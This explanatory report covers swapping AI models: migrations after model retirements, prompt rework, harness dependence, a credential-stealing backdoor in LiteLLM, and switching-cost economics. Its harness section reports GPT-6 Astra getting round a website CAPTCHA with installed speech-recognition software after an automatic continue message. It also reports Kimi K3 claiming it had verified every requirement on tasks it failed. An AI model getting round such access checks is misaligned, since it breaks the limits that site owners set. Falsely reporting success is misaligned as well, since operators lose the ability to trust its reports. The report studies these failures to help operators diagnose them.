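Some suppliers do the translation themselves. Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format once the developer changes the address, access key and model name. Ordinary messages and tool descriptions carry over, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists many settings that cause an error or have no effect. For example, Anthropic ignores "strict", which developers use to make tool calls follow an exact structure. The application would still run, but it might sometimes receive a call from Claude that it could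 not read. The translation also moves all system instructions to the start of the conversation, even those meant to apply only from a later point. Anthropic warns that a heavily adjusted prompt is probably tuned to OpenAI's models and may need reworking.

An abstraction layer, or gateway, lets a developer write requests in one format and converts them for whichever supplier's model the application uses. LiteLLM, an open-source library that does this, also converts usage counts and error messages into OpenAI's format. If a model does not support a setting, LiteLLM raises an error by default. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* explains how to make it discard the setting instead. This keeps the application running, but its behavior may change without anyone noticing.

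A shared format would reduce the need for translation. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) reports that OpenAI released one, called Open Responses, with support from companies including Hugging Face and Vercel. Open Responses' *Specification* covers messages, tool calls, errors and how replies are sent piece by piece. Suppliers can still add their own features, such as built-in web search, and can return a model's reasoning in an encrypted form that only they can read. An application that relies on these features would need changes beyond the model name to move to another supplier.

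### Most migrations came after the shutdown

*When the Model Retires*, a September 2026 study by Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University in Seoul, measured how developers respond to model retirements. Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for changes whose descriptions mentioned a retired model. He found 22,555 such changes, made in 17,703 repositories (projects) between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 involved models that the supplier had already shut down.

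Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched changes and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. Many of the others updated a list of models or moved an application to the model being retired rather than away from it. These false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it. Kim's adjustment for this raised the share of migrations that came after the shutdown from 72% to an estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

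This does not mean that 82% of the applications broke. The researchers classified 40% of the real migrations after a shutdown as repairs to a failed service, 45% as planned changes with no failure mentioned, and 14% as tidying up. Known repairs therefore make up roughly a third of all migrations. The true share could be higher, because developers do not always describe the failure they are fixing. But some applications were not in active use, and others may have stopped using the model before the shutdown.

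Only 9% of late migrations came within a week after the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. The 85 projects that went through more than one retirement were late just as often in later retirements, but their typical delay fell from 45 days to 22.

### Whether longer notice helps

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized versions, but previews may get only two weeks. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, only 13% of migrations came late.

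Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 reduces the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. By that estimate, doubling a 60-day notice would still leave about 75% of migrations late, down from 89%.

The effect is less certain than this calculation suggests, because much of the evidence comes from the Assistants API. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. Most migrations from some other models were late despite fairly long notice. Before adjustment, the late share was 97% for a preview of GPT-4 with vision, which had 183 days' notice, and 98% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 114 days. Across 13 retirements, the link between longer notice and fewer late migrations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

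A firm shutdown date may also affect when developers migrate. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and developers moved away from it at a steady rate from February through July. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, migrations jumped to 25 times their earlier weekly level. Kim could not tell whether Google had switched its model off gradually or fewer of the applications depended on it.

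Developers cannot always count on the promised notice. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months, although its policy requires at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. In the title of a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice". The same model can also have different retirement dates on different cloud platforms.

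Developers can use software to keep track of when models will be shut down. OpenAI now publishes these dates in a form that programs can read, and Kim recommends an automatic check that fails before the date arrives. Such a check would warn developers even when the supplier's email went to a contractor who had left.

### Four ways applications broke

The most obvious breakage was a hard failure, where a feature stopped working because the application called a model that no longer existed and received an error.

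Other applications failed silently. Their error-handling code showed an apology or an empty result, or switched to a demonstration mode, which hid the problem. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The researchers found silent failures in 8% of the real migrations they checked. An operator who switches off a distrusted model could face the same problem, because users may keep acting on answers that no model produced.

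Some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones had accepted, so developers had to change more than the model's name. About 7.5% of the matched changes mentioned settings. The problem persists in the October 2026 version of Anthropic's programming interface, which rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. An abstraction layer could remove the setting, but a developer who had used it to keep answers consistent would need another way to do so.

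The fourth kind came from pinned snapshots, dated versions of a model that developers choose so that its behavior won't change unexpectedly. Pinning worked until the supplier retired that version. Both researchers identified this cause in only six of 118 real migrations.

### How much code the developers changed

The size of the change depended on how the application used the model.

| Type of application | Changes studied | Median files changed | Median lines added |
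|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only: sends instructions and uses the reply | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent: lets the model call tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval: searches stored texts for the model to use | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned: uses a model with extra training | 62 | 14 | 693 |

These figures from *When the Model Retires* include some false matches. Among the changes the researchers confirmed as real migrations, the median change was seven lines for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 lines for the other three types. The gap between simple and complex applications is therefore more reliable than the exact figures. A change can also include unrelated work, and a line count leaves out the time spent on testing.

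When a model is retired, developers who fine-tuned it have to repeat that extra training on a new model. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers cannot start new training there after January 6, 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down. Customers who miss that date would have to train elsewhere or do without fine-tuning.

Many migrations could have been smaller if developers had kept the model's name in a separate settings file. In 94% of migrations, they had written the name in the source code and had to edit the code to change it. In 26%, they had to change it in three or more files.

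Of the migrations that named the new model, only 8% moved to a different supplier, and another 16% added a second supplier while keeping the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave. Staying is often easiest because the supplier recommends a successor and the request format barely changes, but it also gives suppliers some power over prices. Most of these migrations kept the same supplier, so they are weak evidence of how hard it would be to leave one the operator no longer trusts.

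Abstraction layers did not make developers migrate sooner. Only 3% of the migrations were in applications that already had a layer, and 70% of those came after the shutdown, compared with 72% of migrations in applications without one. Someone still had to read the notice, choose a model and decide to switch. The median migration added 20 lines with a layer and eight without, although Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller. Applications with layers may be larger, so this comparison does not show that the layer created more work.

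The 82% may not apply to commercial software, because public code includes hobby projects and abandoned experiments, and companies with paying customers may migrate earlier. Kim could find a migration only if its description named the old model, and missed applications that nobody ever updated. Kim was the study's only author, and the two people who checked the sample belonged to Kim's research group, although they worked without seeing each other's answers. The study is still good evidence that late migration is common.

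### How Tursio migrated its prompts

Tursio sells software that turns questions in plain English into database searches. The software calls a language model an average of 33 times per question, so even rare errors can add up. If each call had a 0.1% chance of spoiling the answer, about 3% of answers would be wrong.

Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and tuned its prompts until they passed every test. OpenAI then gave a year's notice that it would retire the model. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI soon retired that too, with three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. *Prompt Migration* reports that with the old prompts, GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3% of the tests and GPT-4.1 passed 98%.

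The remaining failures affected ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor. When asked how something had changed "over time", it might not sort the results by date unless the prompt included that instruction. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's software could not process. The engineers added explicit rules and more examples to the prompts, expanding some prompts from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

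To prepare for later migrations, Tursio assembled 110 questions based on real use, in three levels of difficulty. Its engineers run them on a new model and use the supplier's guide to rewrite the prompts behind any failures. They repeat this until every question passes, then run the product's older tests and add new questions if any of those tests fail. This procedure shortened Tursio's migrations from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. The engineers risk tuning the prompts too closely to the 110 questions. A separate set of questions, used only at the end, would show whether the prompts also work on cases the engineers had not seen.

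### Choosing a model when each may need its own prompt

A model can look worse than it is if the prompt was written for a different model. But writing the best prompt for every candidate replacement takes time, and a company may have only a couple of months to migrate. The framework that Casey and colleagues developed at Verint in April 2026 tests the existing prompt first and tries to improve it only for the models that do well.

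After the format check, the engineers compared the remaining candidates with the old model on refusals, correct answers, speed and style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku but was too slow.

This approach could reject a model that would have performed best with its own prompt. Verint's results for Nova 2 Lite suggest the risk was modest in this case. The best automatically written prompt improved accuracy on the company's own questions by about eight points, but it raised the refusal rate from 2.1% to 7.5% and did not improve accuracy on a public test set.

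The framework also corrects for mistakes by the automatic grader, a language model that passed about 90.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones on the company's questions. The calculation starts by assuming that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The probability that it is right then rises to 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375), or about 71%, if the grader passes it, and falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.625), or about 13%, if the grader rejects it.

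If the grader passes 80 of 100 answers from one model and 70 of 100 from another, the raw difference is 10 points, but the corrected difference is only about six. Verint had graded few answers by hand, so the framework also calculates a range around this estimate. It rejects a candidate if the range includes a decline. The assumption of even odds pulls every model's estimated accuracy toward 50%, so the method is better for comparing models than for measuring how often each one is right.

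### How an unchanged average can hide regressions

Even a well-graded test can mislead an operator who looks only at the overall score. Suppose a company tests two models on 100 customer questions, 80 about deliveries and 20 about refunds.

| | Correct on deliveries | Correct on refunds | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 of 100 |
| New model | 78 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 90 of 100 |

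Both models score 90% overall, but the new model's accuracy on refunds is 60%, down from 90%. Unless the company had examined the two groups separately, it would discover this only when customers received wrong answers.

Real upgrades show similar patterns. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.5 scored an average of 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on their knowledge benchmark, but 3.2 points lower on its 57 medical questions. Suppliers cannot test for every such case. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said it is "impossible to prevent regression" for every use and prompt, especially when developers tuned the prompts to an older model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

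Comparing the models question by question helps, but a single answer per question was unreliable for these models, as it was for small open ones. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each model, they found 175 cases across all their comparisons where the old model was right and the new one was wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions when judged on the full set of 50 answers. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

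Asking every question 50 times would be expensive for many applications. Tursio's 110 questions, at 33 calls each, would take about 180,000 calls per model. An operator could instead repeat only the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

It also helps to keep the tests somewhere the model's supplier does not control. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its tool for testing models, to close on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move to a different product. A customer who relied on OpenAI for both the model and the testing tool could have had to replace a model and the tests for the new one at about the same time.

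### When the abstraction layer is compromised

An abstraction layer makes it easier to drop an untrustworthy model, but the operator then has to trust the layer. It handles every prompt and reply and usually has access to the keys for several suppliers.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both versions contained code to steal passwords, access keys and other credentials. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that the code could also spread to clusters of connected servers. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) adds that the code installed a backdoor.

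Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malicious code, even if developers never used the library. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes and Willison says a few hours, while LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the library during a window of more than five hours. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. It released a clean version on March 30.

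The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version, because that package pinned its components to exact versions and did not download the new ones automatically. Pinning had caused failures for some users of retired models, but it protected these customers because they could keep using their saved copies of the libraries. A customer cannot keep a copy of a model that runs only on the supplier's computers.

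The published accounts describe stolen credentials, not altered answers. But an attacker who controlled a gateway could also change the replies from every model behind it. The operator might then replace one model after another without removing the cause. A tested way to call at least one model without the gateway would help the operator locate the fault and keep the most important work going.

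## How far AI agents depend on the software around the model

When suppliers retired a model, developers of agents had to change far more code than developers of applications that only send a prompt. An agent works in a loop run by software called a harness. The harness gives the model its tools and context, carries out the model's requests, returns results or error messages, and determines when to retry or stop. An operator who replaces the model usually keeps the harness, so the new model has to work with software that was adjusted to the old one.

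### One step of an agent's work

Suppose an agent has to raise a time limit in a settings file from 30 seconds to 60. The model cannot open the file itself, so it writes a request that names the editing tool, the file, the text to find ("timeout = 30") and the replacement text. The harness parses the request and checks that it has the required fields and that the agent may change this file. It then finds the old text, replaces it and adds a confirmation to the conversation, or an error message if something went wrong. The model uses that message to write its next request.

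Suppose "timeout = 30" occurs twice in the file, once for the website and once for the database. The old model always quoted the neighboring lines too, so the harness found only one match. The new model quotes only the line it is changing. If the harness replaces every match, it changes both timeouts and reports success. The request and the report are both in the right format, but the database now has the wrong timeout, and the model has no sign of the error.

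*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) calls such mismatches the "intent-execution gap". The paper's harness, developed at Amazon's cloud business, rejects an edit that matches more than one place and returns the reason. After a successful edit, it returns the changed lines.

They also found that model families behave differently. GPT models tend to edit files with a particular patch command. Most models do better when the harness numbers the lines of a file, but Grok treated the numbers as part of the text. An instruction to make at least 50 tool calls encouraged Claude models to check more and assume less, while Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached 50.

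### What the Model Context Protocol standardizes

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A company that wants agents to use its database writes a program called an MCP server. The server gives the harness a list of its tools, including each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a machine-readable specification of its inputs. The harness passes this list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the harness sends the request to the server in a standard form, and the server returns a result or an error.

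Connecting 20 tools to five harnesses could take 100 separate connectors without a common standard, but with MCP it takes 20 servers and five harnesses that support the protocol. The operator can also change the model without changing the servers.

MCP does not determine which tool a model chooses, when it uses the tool or what it does after an error. Those choices depend partly on the tools' descriptions, which two models may interpret differently. The protocol also leaves much of the harness's design to the developer, including how much of the conversation to keep, how long a command may run and when to stop the agent.

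An experiment with simulated household tasks shows why a valid tool call may still be useless. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models with 13 tools, then gave them the same functions renamed and grouped into five tools. One model, trained with detailed descriptions and a list of the tools it could use at each step, adapted well to the new format, and 95.7% of its calls were valid. But the simulation rejected 34.9% of those valid calls because the action was impossible at that moment, and the model's success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. A protocol such as MCP could have delivered the rejected calls correctly, but the actions would still have been impossible.

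A model trained with only one-line descriptions got the format wrong in 81.2% of its attempts. It had learned a tool called "Go" and kept inventing similar names, such as "GoTo".

### Model rankings that change with the harness

In October 2026, two research groups published large comparisons of models in different harnesses. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. They also tested GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Their three benchmarks covered general computer tasks, professional work and difficult command-line problems. They scored 6,204 runs, one for each task with each combination of model and harness.

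On the command-line benchmark, the better of the two leading models depended on the harness:

| Harness | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 (of 63) | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |

For each model on each benchmark, the best and worst of these four harnesses typically differed by about 10 points. The largest gap was 27 points, for Claude on the command-line tasks. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. Ten points on the command-line benchmark is only six or seven tasks. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Claude's 27-point gap, which is 17 tasks.

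*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, running every task four times, although one model could not be tested on two of the benchmarks. The typical gap between harnesses was about 16 points. The largest was 74, on a planning test that required keeping track of a lot of information, where MiniMax M3 scored 12.7 in Pi and 87.0 in Codex. Tests like this one probably exaggerate the typical effect, because they depend heavily on how the harness manages the model's context.

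Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of two models could reverse when the software around them changed. On 45 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more than MiniMax M3 in Codex (36.1% to 30.6%) but fewer in OpenCode (32.2% to 62.8%). Results varied a lot between runs. MiniMax in OpenCode solved 82% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with an average of 63% per attempt.

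These comparisons show that an operator cannot safely choose a replacement model from a public ranking made with another harness. They do not show which part of a harness causes a difference, because each harness came with its own tools, instructions and limits. The harness made by a model's own developer is not always the best for that model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that commercial models do best in their makers' own software, but in the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was Claude's best harness on only two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was never the best for GPT.

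### Faults that come from the harness

Li and colleagues also compared records of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses. In one task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move some text in an image. In both Pi and openJiuwen, it wrote a command that left the graphics program waiting forever. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported this to the model, which found the mistake and completed the task. Pi has no time limit unless the model sets one, so that run produced nothing before its 40-minute deadline. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, which helps explain why it did well there.

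OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating an action that fails. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 repeatedly sent an edit request without the required text. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi K3 did not have this problem there.

A run can also end normally without achieving much. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7 on a benchmark of office work spread over several days. In Codex, it finished every run cleanly but scored only 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, it finished 88% of its runs cleanly and scored 70, so an operator who watched only for crashes and malformed output would have preferred Codex despite its much lower score.

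The harness can even affect whether an agent respects a limit. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of them, Pi and DeepSeek Harness, ended the run there. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent an automatic message to continue working. The model then installed speech-recognition software and solved the audio version of the test, and the benchmark gave this run full marks.

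This was a single case, but it shows how an operator could misdiagnose a fault. An operator who saw only the openJiuwen run might replace the model but keep the automatic message, which could then cause the same behavior in the new model. Before replacing a model for misbehavior, an operator should try to reproduce the behavior in a different harness.

### Training a model and its harness together

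Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its more successful actions more likely. The model makes these attempts in a harness, the software around the model, so it can learn habits that work only in that harness. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a programming model, warns that a model may learn to rely on the order in which its training harness presents the conversation, or on the harness's cues about when to reflect and stop.

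Agents may depend more on the harness if developers also adapt it during training. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a small model to fix software bugs while another AI model revised its tools. As training went on, the small model ran fewer tests on its own repairs, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. In response, the other model changed the tool that prepares repairs so that it ran the tests automatically. This improved the agent, but testing now depended more on the harness and less on the model.

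After training, Tang and colleagues replaced the adapted tools with the original basic ones. The success rate fell by 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Much of this loss had nothing to do with joint training, because the new tools also helped a similar model that had never trained with them:

| Benchmark | Loss when the jointly trained model lost the tools | Gain when the other model received the tools | Difference |
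|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.7 points | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 4.7 points | 2.3 points | 2.4 points |

The last column is a better estimate of how much the model had come to depend on its own harness. The effect is modest, and it comes from one small model that Tang and colleagues trained only once.

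In *JoMoHa* (November 2026), Wu, Lan and colleagues found a larger effect. They trained one model to do simulated household tasks and another to write its harness. When they trained the two in long alternating phases, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 31.5%. To find out why, they tested an earlier and a later version of the task model with the same saved harness. The harness lowered the earlier version's success rate by 4 points, from 82.5% to 78.5%, and the later version's by 17 points, from 48.0% to 31.0%.

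In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a programming error, the harness didn't record that the sponge was clean and kept directing the model to clean it. The earlier version of the model finished the task anyway, but the later version, which could do the task in 14 turns without this harness, looped until it ran out of turns.

The later version had also become much worse on its own, so it is a poor stand-in for a good replacement model. Wu and colleagues got better results when they coordinated the training of the two models, reaching 97.0%. The harnesses from that training were also easier to reuse. An earlier version of the task model worked as well with a harness saved late in training as with the one saved at the same time as itself. Joint training therefore does not have to make a harness useless to other models, though this test used two versions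 of one model, not models from different suppliers.

A trivial change to the harness, the software around the model, can make a trained model fail at most of its tasks. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small model to use web pages, then reversed the order of the fields in the information it received. The model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, although the contents and the correct decisions stayed the same. Presenting the menu of actions as a list had almost no effect.

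Mu and colleagues separate what a harness makes possible from how well a model uses it:

score = ceiling − mismatch

The model's score is the ceiling minus the mismatch. The ceiling is the best score any model could achieve in the harness, and the mismatch is what this model loses through its own poor decisions. The score combines success with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior. With the fields in their original order, the score was 0.438 − 0.015 = 0.423. Reversing the fields left the ceiling at 0.438 but raised the mismatch to 0.484, so the score fell to −0.046.

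If an operator can train a replacement model further, the model's first results in a new harness may not show how well it will do after that training. In another test, a harness that let the model make two clicks at once lowered its success rate at first. After more training, the model did better in this harness than a copy that had trained equally long in the old one, so an operator who ran only a quick trial would have rejected the better combination.

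Developers can make a model less dependent on its harness by training it in several. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained this way consistently did better in configurations they had not seen than models trained in one harness. In an earlier experiment, described in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), a model trained in one harness gained 4.6 points in Codex, which was new to it. A model trained in three harnesses gained 20.3 points, but Codex was one of the three, so this result does not show that the skill carries over to an unfamiliar harness.

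### Whether stronger models are easier to exchange

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a June 2026 survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues, seems to show that the harness matters less as models improve. It collected results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%.

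Much of this contrast comes from one old result, the 33.6% entry dated June 2024. The other five harnesses scored between 49.0% and 53.6%, so without that entry the older model's range is 4.6 points, almost the same as the 4.4 points for the later models. The later range also covers only three harnesses and mixes two models, since the lowest score is from Opus 4 and the other two are from Opus 4.5.

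The later models still failed more than a fifth of the benchmark's tasks, so a better harness could have gained many more points. But newer models may do well in any harness on this kind of task because their developers trained them for it. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one explanation for its results.

One study compared a simple harness (the software around the model) with a more elaborate one, using ten models from two families. On fixing software problems, the elaborate harness's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. On writing whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate harness, which raised the strongest Qwen model's score from 42.9 to 51.7. Stronger models may therefore need less help with familiar tasks but make more use of a good harness on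 open-ended ones.

Other results also suggest that strong models can still be hard to exchange. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the survey found that Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4% across harnesses and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code but 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses tested. An operator who could not adapt the harness would be safer with GLM-5.1, even though Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in its best harness.

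Gupta and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models can be interchangeable. Using one harness with small adjustments for different model families, they matched or beat 61 of 66 published scores across seven families. This suggests that most of a harness can stay the same when the model changes, but an operator still needs time to find the right adjustments and check for regressions.

### What a behavioral specification would have to contain

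The interface of the file-editing tool fits on a page. For a model to be a drop-in replacement, the operator would also need to specify how it should behave, including when it should use a tool, ask a person for help or stop, and what it should do after an error. The specification would also need to include actions the model must never take, such as getting around a CAPTCHA.

The software around the model would also have to define when a task is finished and what evidence the model needs before reporting success. Li and colleagues examined 45 command-line tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model's final report said it had verified every requirement.

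The specification should also cover cost. On the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. The specification would also have to set acceptable failure rates, with stricter limits for more harmful mistakes, and list the changes to the harness and its inputs that should make no difference, such as reordering the fields.

A test set can check parts of such a specification but cannot replace it. If an agent takes ten steps and has 20 possible actions at each, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences, and a few hundred tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. In the settings-file example, tests in which "timeout = 30" appeared only once would not reveal the difference between the old model and the new one.

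An operator can estimate how often the model fails by testing a random sample of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the operator can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still fail almost 100 of them.

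This estimate holds only if the tests are a random sample of the work the agent will do, run in the harness it will use. Tests with the fields in their original order would not have revealed the collapse that Mu and colleagues found. A few hundred ordinary tasks would also be unlikely to expose a rare or deliberately hidden fault.

The operator can make the specification smaller by limiting the agent's job, which is one reason combat drone software is easier to compare. The harness can also enforce some rules, such as spending limits and bans on changing certain files, whichever model is running. But such rules cannot ensure that the model makes the right change to a file it is allowed to edit. For that, the operator still needs to run tests based on its own work whenever the model or the harness changes, and to have people check some of the results after the replacement goes into service.

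## The economics of lock-in and the removal of Huawei equipment

An operator that wants to be able to replace a component has to pay in advance for an open interface, a set of tests or a second supplier, and may never use them. Economists have studied what this ability is worth, mostly for customers who want a better price or product. A customer that distrusts its supplier has more at stake, as phone companies in the United States and Britain learned when their governments wanted them to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their networks.

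### Why suppliers charge little at first and more later

A customer faces a switching cost when changing suppliers would mean repeating an investment it has made in its current one. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain how switching costs affect prices using a simple model in which two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs a supplier c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer s. Neither supplier can commit to its second-period price in advance.

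In the second period, the rival will offer a price equal to its cost, c₂. The current supplier can charge almost c₂ + s, because a customer who leaves must pay the rival c₂ plus the switching cost s. Both suppliers foresee this extra profit and compete for it in the first period, which drives the first price down to s below the cost of supply, or c₁ − s. If the service costs 100 to supply in each period and switching costs 30, the customer pays 70 and then 130. The total is 200, the same as without a switching cost.

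A seller that prices below cost is therefore not necessarily trying to drive out rivals, and a high price later does not prove that the customer got a bad deal overall. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The offers fit the model, though the companies may also have wanted publicity or a chance to demonstrate their products.

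Real markets usually work less well than the model. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a printer that sells below cost but needs expensive ink. People buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. Suppliers may also spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, or concentrate on their existing customers and stop competing for their rivals' customers. According to Klemperer, switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models and in the few laboratory experiments, but there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

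Governments have faced lock-in with computers before. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of US federal agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to stay with their current supplier even after controlling for other reasons to prefer it. By the end of the decade, some agencies were using their purchasing rules to make suppliers build machines compatible with competitors' products.

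A long contract can limit later price increases, but if it fixes the price of an AI service and not its quality, the supplier can recover its profit by providing slower service or a cheaper model. Farrell and Klemperer note that customers may be better off without price protection, because a higher price can harm them less than a worse product.

### The value of a threat to leave

A supplier that believes its customer could leave may hold its price down even if the customer never leaves. If an open interface reduces the switching cost in the example from 30 to 10, the second-period price falls from 130 to 110, and the customer saves 20 without switching. A customer that has already run some of its work on a competitor's product can threaten to leave more credibly than one that only has a contractual right to do so.

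In the simplest version of the model, a new customer would gain nothing from the interface, because the supplier would raise its first price from 70 to 90. The interface does save money for customers who are already locked in, and for new customers in markets where suppliers do not pass on all their later profits as early discounts.

American businesses once had to give up their toll-free telephone number if they changed phone company. According to research cited by Farrell and Klemperer, the largest company cut its prices substantially after customers gained the right to keep their numbers. The number of customers who leave can therefore be a poor measure of competition. In the study of retired models, only 8% of migrations that named a new model changed supplier, but this does not show that suppliers can charge whatever they like.

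Distrust weakens the customer's bargaining position. In the model, the current supplier and its rival limit each other's prices, but that limit disappears once the customer rules out its current supplier on security grounds. A single remaining supplier can charge as much as the customer is able to pay. If two remain, they have to compete, and the customer pays about 100 for the service plus 30 for the move. A customer preparing for a loss of trust therefore needs two acceptable alternatives to be sure of a reasonable price.

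### What a replaceable module is worth

In their book *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School treat a replaceable module as an option, which gives its owner the right to replace the module but no obligation to do so. They estimate the value of that option as:

V = σ√n·Q(k) − C·k − Z

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | The module's technical potential: how widely the value of new designs is likely to vary, per design task |
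| n | The number of design tasks in the module, a measure of its size |
| k | The number of candidate replacements that the owner develops or tries |
| Q(k) | The expected result of the best of k candidates, in standard deviations, counting the result as zero if all of them are worse than the current module |
| C | The cost of developing and testing one candidate |
| Z | The cost of changing other parts of the system to suit the new module |

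The square root appears because the tasks vary independently. Those that turn out better than expected partly offset those that turn out worse, so the spread of results for the whole module grows more slowly than its size. A wide spread makes the option more valuable, because the owner can use a very good candidate and reject a very bad one. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) compares technical potential to volatility, which raises the value of a financial option in the same way.

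Suppose σ√n is 10 and each candidate costs 1. With two candidates, Q is about 0.68, so the expected gain is 6.8 and the candidates cost 2. The option is then worth 2.8 if changing the rest of the system costs 2, and −0.2 if changing it costs 5.

| Candidates | Q(k) | Expected gain | Cost of candidates | Value if Z = 2 | Value if Z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
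| 2 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 8.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

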